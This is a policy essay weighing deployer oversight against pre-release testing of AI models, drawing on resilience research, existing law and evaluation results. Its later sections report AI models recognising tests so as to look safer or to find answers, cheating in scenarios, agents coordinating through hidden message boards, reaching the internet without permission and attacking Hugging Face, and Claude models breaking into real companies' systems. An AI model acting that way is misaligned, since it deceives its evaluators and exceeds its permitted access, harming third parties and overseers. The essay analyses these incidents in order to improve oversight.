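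Nobody has shown that answering these questions reduces harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, which they describe as principles, not proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that someone who is named may fear blame and choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging how people made a decision instead of how it turned out, but admit that this only reduces the problem.

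### Airlines, medicines and reactors

Older industries give operators their own safety duties. An airline must run a safety management system even though another company built its aircraft and a regulator certified the design. The company that operates a nuclear plant is mainly responsible for its safety, whoever designed the reactor. Medicines fit this pattern less well, because the drug company must collect and report side effects, while doctors and pharmacists decide who takes the drug and often see bad reactions first.

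McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use the example of a humanoid robot to illustrate the reason for such duties. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the main protection is to limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to disable it before they start work. The manufacturer could try to prepare for every setting, but one of the three advised on an electric-car motor and found it harder to cover all the ways carmakers might fit it than to analyse one actual design. A frontier model has far more uses than a motor, and deployers can add to its abilities by connecting tools.

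The comparison with airlines is weakest on speed. An airline can fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while an AI supplier may change its product every month. McDermid and colleagues explain that traditional safety work focused on the decision to put a system into use and examined later updates less closely. They find that this work already has difficulty keeping pace with AI in vehicles. A hospital might take ten weeks to check a triage tool whose supplier replaces the underlying model every four weeks. By the time the hospital finished, the version it checked would be two releases out of date. It could ask the supplier to keep the old version running and go without the improvements, or accept each new version and rely on checks of an earlier one.

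Frequent model updates do much less damage to controls that don't depend on the model. A cap on what an agent may pay works the same way after an update, and so does a rule that a nurse must see every patient whom the tool rates as low risk. Wang's criterion about rules that survive a change of software is important here, whatever the merits of his product. Rapid change makes a model harder to validate and gives the deployer more reason to limit what the model can do. The deployer still needs to sample the results, because neither control detects whether an update has made the tool worse.

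Operator duties have also failed in older industries. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine injured several hospital patients, some fatally. Kroll and colleagues say people ignored or discounted the incidents because operators and regulators assessed risk poorly. Pilots of the 737 MAX could not allow for differences that nobody had told them about. Airlines are also licensed specialists, whereas almost any business can deploy AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may be able to read a safety check and plan around it.

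### Why some of its supporters distrust deployers

Mulligan and her co-authors also want to shift attention from models to their uses, but they expect less of deployers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose that deployers assess their own uses of AI rather than the full range of AI risks. A hospital, for example, can start from the ways a triage tool might hurt patients and work backwards to the causes, but it is not equipped to judge whether the underlying model could help somebody build a weapon.

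Mulligan and her co-authors compare the focus on models with the focus on levees after Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The recovery effort produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. This is a fair criticism of relying on model tests, and it applies equally to relying on a single deployer, which is also only one part of a larger system. If 500 banks each check their own agent carefully, none may notice that all 500 agents would make the same mistake on the same day. Mulligan and her co-authors therefore want policymakers to begin by mapping all the organisations and technical parts that contribute to a given harm.

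They are equally doubtful about self-assessment, because firms are not independent of their commercial interests and their routines can filter out bad news before it reaches anyone who would act on it. Leaving risk management to developers and deployers, they say, often amounts to self-regulation. They want regulators to require, or at least reward, the involvement of outside experts, and they give a working example from child protection. Independent experts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, identify illegal images, and the center shares digital fingerprints of them so that platforms can remove copies automatically without having to employ such experts themselves.

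If they are right, a law that only required every deployer to assess its own AI would create a lot of paperwork but do little to improve safety. The stronger proposal limits what each deployer is asked to examine and involves outsiders in the examination.

### What "as much as" could mean

The claim that deployer oversight matters as much as testing could mean that the two prevent equal amounts of harm. Some invented figures show what that would take. Suppose that people would otherwise carry out 100 harmful uses of AI in a year, 80 of them with models that somebody has tested. Testing stops 60% of those 80, or 48, which leaves 52. If deployers then catch half of the rest, 26 remain:

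100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 26

On these figures, testing and deployers' checks are almost equally valuable. Without testing, 50 harmful uses remain, and without deployers' checks, 52 remain. Removing each in turn is fairer than crediting testing with 48 and deployers with 26, because testing leads in that split only by being counted first. Without any testing, deployers would have caught 50.

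The sum assumes that deployers are as likely to catch the uses that testing missed as any others. Kroll and colleagues warn against multiplying probabilities as though failures were random. McDermid and colleagues use the term "common mode failure" for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. A deployer that bases its checks on the developer's test report could easily miss the same uses as the developer. If it catches only a quarter of the 32 uses that got past testing, but still catches half of the 20 that involved untested models, it stops 18 and 34 remain.

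If deployers instead check things that testers can't see, such as whether a payment is going to an approved supplier, they might catch three quarters of those 32, leaving only 18 uses.

Attackers outside any supervised institution change the result more. If they are behind half of the 100 uses, spread evenly between tested and untested models, they account for 26 of the 52 uses that get past testing. Deployers checking their own use of AI catch none of those 26. The table gives the result for each assumption, and for shared blind spots and outside attackers together.

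| Assumption | Left after testing | Caught by deployers | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 52 | 26 | 26 |
| Deployers see what testers can't | 52 | 34 | 18 |
| Shared blind spots | 52 | 18 | 34 |
| Half the uses come from outside attackers | 52 | 13 | 39 |
| Shared blind spots and outside attackers | 52 | 9 | 43 |

With outside attackers and no shared blind spots, removing the tests would add 36 harmful uses and removing deployers' checks would add 13, so testing prevents almost three times as many. A misdirected payment and an epidemic also each count as one harmful use. If most of the harm comes from a few catastrophes caused by outsiders, the claim that testing and deployers' checks prevent equal harm is wrong.

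A second meaning is that deployer oversight is so neglected that it deserves as much new effort as testing. This could be true even if testing prevents more harm in total. In the earlier figures with independent checks, if the same money could raise either the share that testing stops from 60% to 61% or the share that deployers catch from 50% to 55%, spending it on testing would prevent 0.4 more harmful uses, while spending it on deployer oversight would prevent 2.6 more.

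There is some evidence that oversight is neglected. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. In another survey, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running in their systems, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. IBM sells tools for governing AI, and a vendor of control tools commissioned the other survey, so there is little reason to trust the exact percentages. The surveys also don't measure how much harm an extra dollar of supervision would prevent, which this version of the claim depends on.

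The remaining possibility is that each kind of oversight works badly without the other. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and the underlying model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in them. The bank's head of payments needs to know this before she decides how much the agent may pay on its own, and she will probably learn it from the developer or an outside tester. The tester can't know that the bank has connected the model to its payment system, or that nobody checks payments below $5,000. Leveson's and Wang's arguments support this reading best, since both are about how the parts of a system fit together. This reading doesn't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it at home to plan an attack, because there is no institution between the developer and the user to oversee.

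## Two other views: protect likely targets, or rely on existing law

Some researchers expect attackers with downloaded models to become a common problem, one that neither a supervisor nor the developer can stop. They think dangerous abilities will spread despite testing and supervision, so they would put more effort into protecting likely targets such as hospitals, power grids and elections. Others think ordinary law already deals with most of what deployers do wrong, and that new duties would mainly delay useful AI.

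### Protecting likely targets

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controls on models will become less effective over time. One reason is that training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators who want to control models with a given level of ability must therefore monitor ever smaller companies and eventually, perhaps, individuals. Safeguards also fail because some developers leave them out, users strip them from open-weight models, and thieves may steal closed models. Even controls that work obstruct good uses. For example, a model that has "unlearned" virology is less useful to a student or a vaccine researcher.

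Bernardi and colleagues ask what a society can do once a model exists and has spread. They describe five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Testing and release decisions affect the first two steps, while adaptation affects the other three. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

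The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing phishing emails to a company's staff. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company can train staff to spot such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. To remedy the harm, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't trust them.

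The damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the loss from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 40 attempts a year on an industry, a quarter succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the total loss is $20 million. If avoidance reduces the attempts to 30, defence reduces the success rate to one in ten, and remedy halves the loss from each success, the total falls to $3 million, even though the criminals still have the same model. Results at a single company can overstate the overall benefit, because a criminal who gives up on one target may move to another with worse defences.

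Adaptation overlaps with deployer oversight. One risk Bernardi and colleagues consider is that institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI systems that people can't effectively oversee. Their suggestions include limits on automation in high-stakes decisions, a human in the loop, audits and shared incident reporting. They offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. A supervisor of deployers would also want much of this. The two approaches differ mainly when the institution is a target.

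The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the expert survey that Dobbe criticised, sorts resilience measures into four groups: those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it, and adapt society to the next one. If AI eliminated many jobs, for example, monitoring which occupations were at risk would count as resistance, unemployment insurance as absorption, retraining as recovery, and lifelong learning as adaptation. The report describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work against harms from AI.

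Researchers are starting to fill that gap. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes societal resilience as one of its four main research areas, and the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a society could cope. Resilience is difficult to measure partly because people disagree about the goal. Some expect a resilient system to keep its structure under stress, while others expect it to change.

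### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience over prohibitions or liability. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people remained in control. They think nobody can reliably work out AI's risks before people deploy it, so they doubt that advance analysis or prohibitions will work well. They consider liability better, but it is often unclear what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

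They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think governments couldn't enforce that for long, and that it would create single points of failure, as the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s, when computer worms exploited it. They would usually place control at the lowest possible level, with deployers and users, so their view partly supports deployer oversight.

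Some of the policies they favour, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. Others, such as encouraging open-weight releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to reverse them.

Much of the 2025 essay is about the slow adoption of AI. It cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Such figures soon go out of date, but the argument for resilience doesn't rely on them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

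They are fairly optimistic about software, because automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and came to be used mainly for defense. But they expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk during the transition. The outlook is worse for biology, where attackers already have the advantage and AI may increase it, according to one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

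Kapoor and Narayanan also consider a government measure more "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, if it burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, sent the following month, comes close to meeting all three criteria. A rule requiring a bank to cap what its payment agent can spend is much less extraordinary, because it burdens the organisation that would make the mistake and a regulator can adopt it through ordinary procedures. By these criteria, deployer oversight should be easier to justify than a power to block releases.

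### How long defenders have

If dangerous abilities are going to spread, it matters when. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the best model keeps getting more expensive to train, while any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

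Defenders can use the buffer to prepare. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models closed for a while, and testers by recognising a dangerous ability earlier. Pre-release testing therefore helps this approach even if nobody blocks a release because of it.

Estimates of the buffer usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. One of the most detailed is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British institute described earlier. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older, although AISI considers that result weaker evidence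 because it comes from fewer tests.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates by that research group, and CAISI, the American testing centre, has published its own.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall, average since January | 4 |
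| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test used. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but it was only five months behind on AISI's short tasks. Whether the gap is shrinking is also unclear. AISI's estimate for hacking has fallen from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's latest estimate is near the top of AISI's new range. All of these estimates are under a year.

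They may still overstate the time available. AISI thinks its tests slightly underrate open-weight models, and an attacker who gets around the safeguards on a closed model doesn't have to wait. On the other hand, AISI's comparison doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Part of the buffer also passes before defenders can act. Suppose open-weight models match a new ability six months after the closed model's release. If testers take one month to publish a warning and a hospital needs nine more to approve, buy and install better protection, the hospital is exposed for four months. If the developer had shared the model with defenders three months before release, the exposure would fall to one month. These numbers are invented, but slow defenses are a familiar problem. The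 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once. She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

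### Who would pay for resilience

Resilience is partly a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a hospital could run an incident-reporting system for $100,000 a year that would save it $60,000 and, by warning other hospitals, save them $200,000. The system would save hospitals more than it costs, but a hospital that considers only its own budget won't pay for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers have limited reason to pay either, since they bear only part of the cost of the risks they create.

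The sums spent on resilience so far are mostly small. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund, and Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger, but it covers several causes, and the total doesn't show how much will go to resilience. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change.

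The usual reply is that governments exist to pay for public goods. They can offer tax credits, promise to buy a defensive product once someone develops it, or fund the research, as the US defence research agency DARPA did with work that led to the internet. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little of this for AI. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas the president can restrict a few AI companies on his own. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary government processes than rely on such restrictions. That would have many other benefits, but it is a lot to expect within a six-month buffer.

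A quicker solution is to make institutions pay for their own protection. If a bank's supervisor requires backups, the bank can spread the cost among its customers. A school or a small town has no comparable way to raise the money and would need a grant.

How well an institution's preparations work may also depend on other institutions. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights remained delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail. A bank with excellent backups could be similarly disrupted if its telephone company had none.

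### Relying on existing law

People who would rely on existing law argue that it still applies when an institution uses AI. A bank is still regulated as a bank, and a hospital still owes its patients reasonable care. The US Food and Drug Administration already supervises AI in medical devices. Sector regulators can also respond to new problems. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and regulators responded with new rules that allowed exchanges to halt trading.

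Competition is also supposed to provide some protection. Organisations usually try AI on unimportant tasks first, and a supplier whose product fails at those is unlikely to sell it for important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that anyone would give real power to a system that misreads its instructions. This argument is less reassuring about a system that works well for its buyer but harms someone else.

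Narayanan and Kapoor hold this view only in part, since they want new rules where AI takes on consequential work that no regulator covers. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that generative AI causes now, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

One argument against extra duties is that they would burden small organisations most. If a law required each deployer to carry out an assessment and keep records at a cost of $40,000 a year, a large bank that makes two million decisions a year with AI would pay two cents a decision. A credit union that makes 4,000 would pay $10 a decision, which may be more than the tool saves. Small deployers could share an assessment of a model they all buy from the same supplier, but each would still have to examine how it uses the model.

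Badly drawn categories make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a law treats everything in insurance or hiring as high-risk, software that only reads scanned forms may face the same rules as software that decides who gets paid. A law that sorts decisions only into "automated" and "not automated" also gives organisations no reason to develop oversight in which people check some decisions closely and leave others alone.

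Governments may be the best example of the downsides of caution. In late 2024, AWS surveyed 839 technology managers in government, education, healthcare and non-profit organisations, and 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI. AWS sells cloud services to such organisations, and the figure is now two years old. People turn to general chatbots for help with tax and welfare rules, partly because governments offer so little of their own. An agency's caution doesn't stop them getting bad advice from AI, and the agency never sees that advice. An agency that waits may also have to buy AI quickly in a crisis, with little time to test it.

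But rules are only part of the reason for the delay. A review of plans that US agencies published by October 2024 found that the agencies also lacked money, skilled staff, computing equipment and usable data. Rushing can also cause problems. New York City launched a chatbot, apparently without enough testing, and it told businesses to break the law.

The most serious argument is that people suffer when an institution doesn't use AI that would improve on its current practice. Suppose 400 seriously ill patients come to a hospital each year. Staff now miss 20 of them and would miss 12 with a triage tool. A rule that delays the tool for a year would leave eight more patients without the care they need.

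It is hard to know whether a new tool is better than current practice. A sepsis detection tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already suspected the condition. If the hospital in the example relied on a tool with the same miss rate, it would miss about 267 of the 400 patients. The hospital could first run the tool alongside its staff for a while, without acting on the results, to find out whether it was better than current practice. Requiring such a trial would cause some delay, but much less harm than using a worse tool.

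Critics of relying on existing law object that courts act after the harm and need somebody to hold responsible. This is a serious problem with outside attackers, and it is unclear who should answer for an open-weight model that someone has altered to do harm. It is much less serious with deployers such as banks, which are easy to identify. Bernardi and colleagues also observe that the prospect of punishment influences people before any harm occurs. A hospital that expects to pay damages for its mistakes has a reason to check the triage tool before using it.

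But a patient whom the hospital sent home may never learn that software rated her as low risk, and her lawyer may be unable to show that a person would have decided differently. Existing law therefore works better with an extra duty on the deployer to record what its AI recommended and what the staff did next.

New rules can also speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose legal position in the United States was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration set requirements in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly because operators knew what they were allowed to do.

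## What testing before release can and cannot show

The case for testing before release depends on how well laboratory results predict what will happen in a bank or hospital months later, and that depends on what the tests measure.

### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. They often measure hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they hide a piece of information on a machine in a fictional network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs these exercises without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, because it wants to know what the underlying model can do.

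A safeguard evaluation measures whether a model's protections against misuse work. Testers request forbidden help, look for ways around the refusals, and count the harmless requests that classifiers block. A model can be very good at hacking and also well guarded, so a developer needs to test both its capabilities and its safeguards. Developers also run alignment evaluations, which examine how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat or exceed its instructions.

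A capability test is more convincing when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a fictional network clearly has the ability, but one that fails may just have lacked time or the right tools. Testers are also running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

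Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a model gets through *n* independent test runs without a failure, and the runs resemble real use, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is no higher than about:

3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 perfect runs, the bank in the earlier example could be confident only that its payment agent misreads no more than about one invoice in 1,000. At 1,000 invoices a day, the agent could still average about one mistake a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million runs.

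### From a result to a release decision

A test result alone doesn't determine whether a developer should release a model, because the developer must also judge what somebody could do with the tested ability outside the laboratory, how often the safeguards would stop them, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model underlying both could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It admitted some uncertainty about this. It then released the model as Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards, for general use, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, for vetted users.

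Tests had a larger effect in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. A hospital using the model to summarise patient records would not have discovered this ability, because it would have had no reason to ask the model to attack a network and probably no staff who could interpret the result. If it had found the danger anyway, it could have stopped using the model but could not have prevented others from using it.

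Specialist testers can also compare many models over time. Britain's AISI now estimates that AI's performance on hacking tasks has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of eight months, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A bank needs to know how quickly attackers are improving, but it would have trouble seeing such a trend if it tested only the models it buys.

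People can still disagree about what the evidence justifies. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When it later reviewed the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Better test questions alone would not settle these disagreements, which are a reason to have outside reviewers.

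### Abilities that arrive after the test

A model can become more capable after its release even if nobody retrains it. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three main sources of such gains:

- **Inference gains** come from using more computing power when the model works on a problem. With a new method of this kind, a small Qwen model performed about as well as larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
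- **Systems gains** come from changes made around or on top of the model, such as tools, better instructions, narrow fine-tuning, or software that coordinates several copies. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gains** come from something the developer's testers don't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

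Developers try to anticipate these gains by testing models with good tools and plenty of computing power. But they can't try every combination, and a method that somebody discovers after release can spread quickly. Copying a good set of instructions costs almost nothing, unlike training a frontier model, which is very expensive. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

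Better testing could reduce this problem. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is an easier question than what the model could ever do. Developers can also repeat their tests as tools improve, though for open-weight models the results come too late.

Asset gains are different because often only the deployer can test for them. If an army connects a model to classified weapons data, the army is the first organisation able to find out what the two can do together. Few organisations hold such assets, so this applies mainly to governments. Goemans and colleagues also expect some risks to come from many systems interacting, such as trading agents reacting to one another, and testing one model alone cannot reveal these risks.

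Most of the people who wrote the paper work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if regulators paid less attention to its models. But one of the measures they propose is oversight of the companies that develop the models.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model could mislead testers by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

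Recognizing a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to find obscure facts on the web, but instead worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. A developer may add unnecessary safeguards if it overestimates a model's ability, or leave out necessary ones if it overestimates the model's honesty.

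In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found signs of evaluation awareness influencing a choice in 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which quotes these numbers, complains that Anthropic's wording makes it unclear how common the awareness is, and that the company gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the other test results for evaluation awareness.

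In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. His figures come from different tests than Anthropic's, so the two sets can't be combined into a single trend. But OpenAI also found that its models reasoned more about being evaluated as training progressed.

A small experiment on Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a scenario that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the result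 raises the possibility that Fable 5.2's almost perfect record on most of peralice's other scenarios came partly from recognising them as tests.

Researchers have also tried suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. In one such test on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The rate was still lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any such intervention. Awareness had therefore made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better than it was, but had not hidden drastically worse behaviour.

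The effect on a release decision can be large even so. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a dangerous tendency and *d* the chance that the test would reveal it, and assume that harmless models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose that *p* is 20% and the test would catch nine dangerous models in ten. After a pass, the chance of danger falls to 2.4%. If dangerous models recognise half the tests and behave well in those, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance of danger after a pass is 12%. (All these figures are invented.)

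Developers could measure the problem better by running each test with and without clues that it is a test, and publishing the difference. Removing a model's awareness of being tested is much harder, because training against it might only make it less visible, as Hobbhahn warns. A bank that samples its agent's decisions on real invoices doesn't have to make a test look convincing, an advantage that developers can't easily reproduce. But the bank can do this only after it has begun using the agent, which is too late for irreversible harms.

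### When the test does the harm

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that their models had attacked real organisations during evaluations of hacking ability.

OpenAI's problems began in May, while it was training a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave messages for one another, and that some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity in May, but the people who later led the response did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.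 In early July the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its hacking evaluations.

By 8 July the agents had set up another board. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly. Some were impossible, although its designers had not intended this. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

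METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with help from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not switched on, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

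Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, whose models had carried it out, did not trace it to the agents through its own monitoring until 19 July, and connected them with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused part of its training of models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. Staff who respond to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

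OpenAI had not applied its usual protections to the evaluation. It later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tasks. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable because OpenAI improved its monitors with this incident in mind. METR's investigation provides some outside evidence about the agents, but OpenAI set the scope and excluded its own response and the later attack on OpenAI's systems.

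OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it recognised that the target was real. The earliest of these runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them only in July. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and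 neither had noticed anything.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

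Mythos 5 had been on the market since June. Anthropic admitted that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, and it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". This is strong evidence that a developer's tests can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic says that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

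After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic knew what to look for and could build a better test. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Nobody had previously tested Claude on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic can add this case to its tests, but it expects that other gaps remain.

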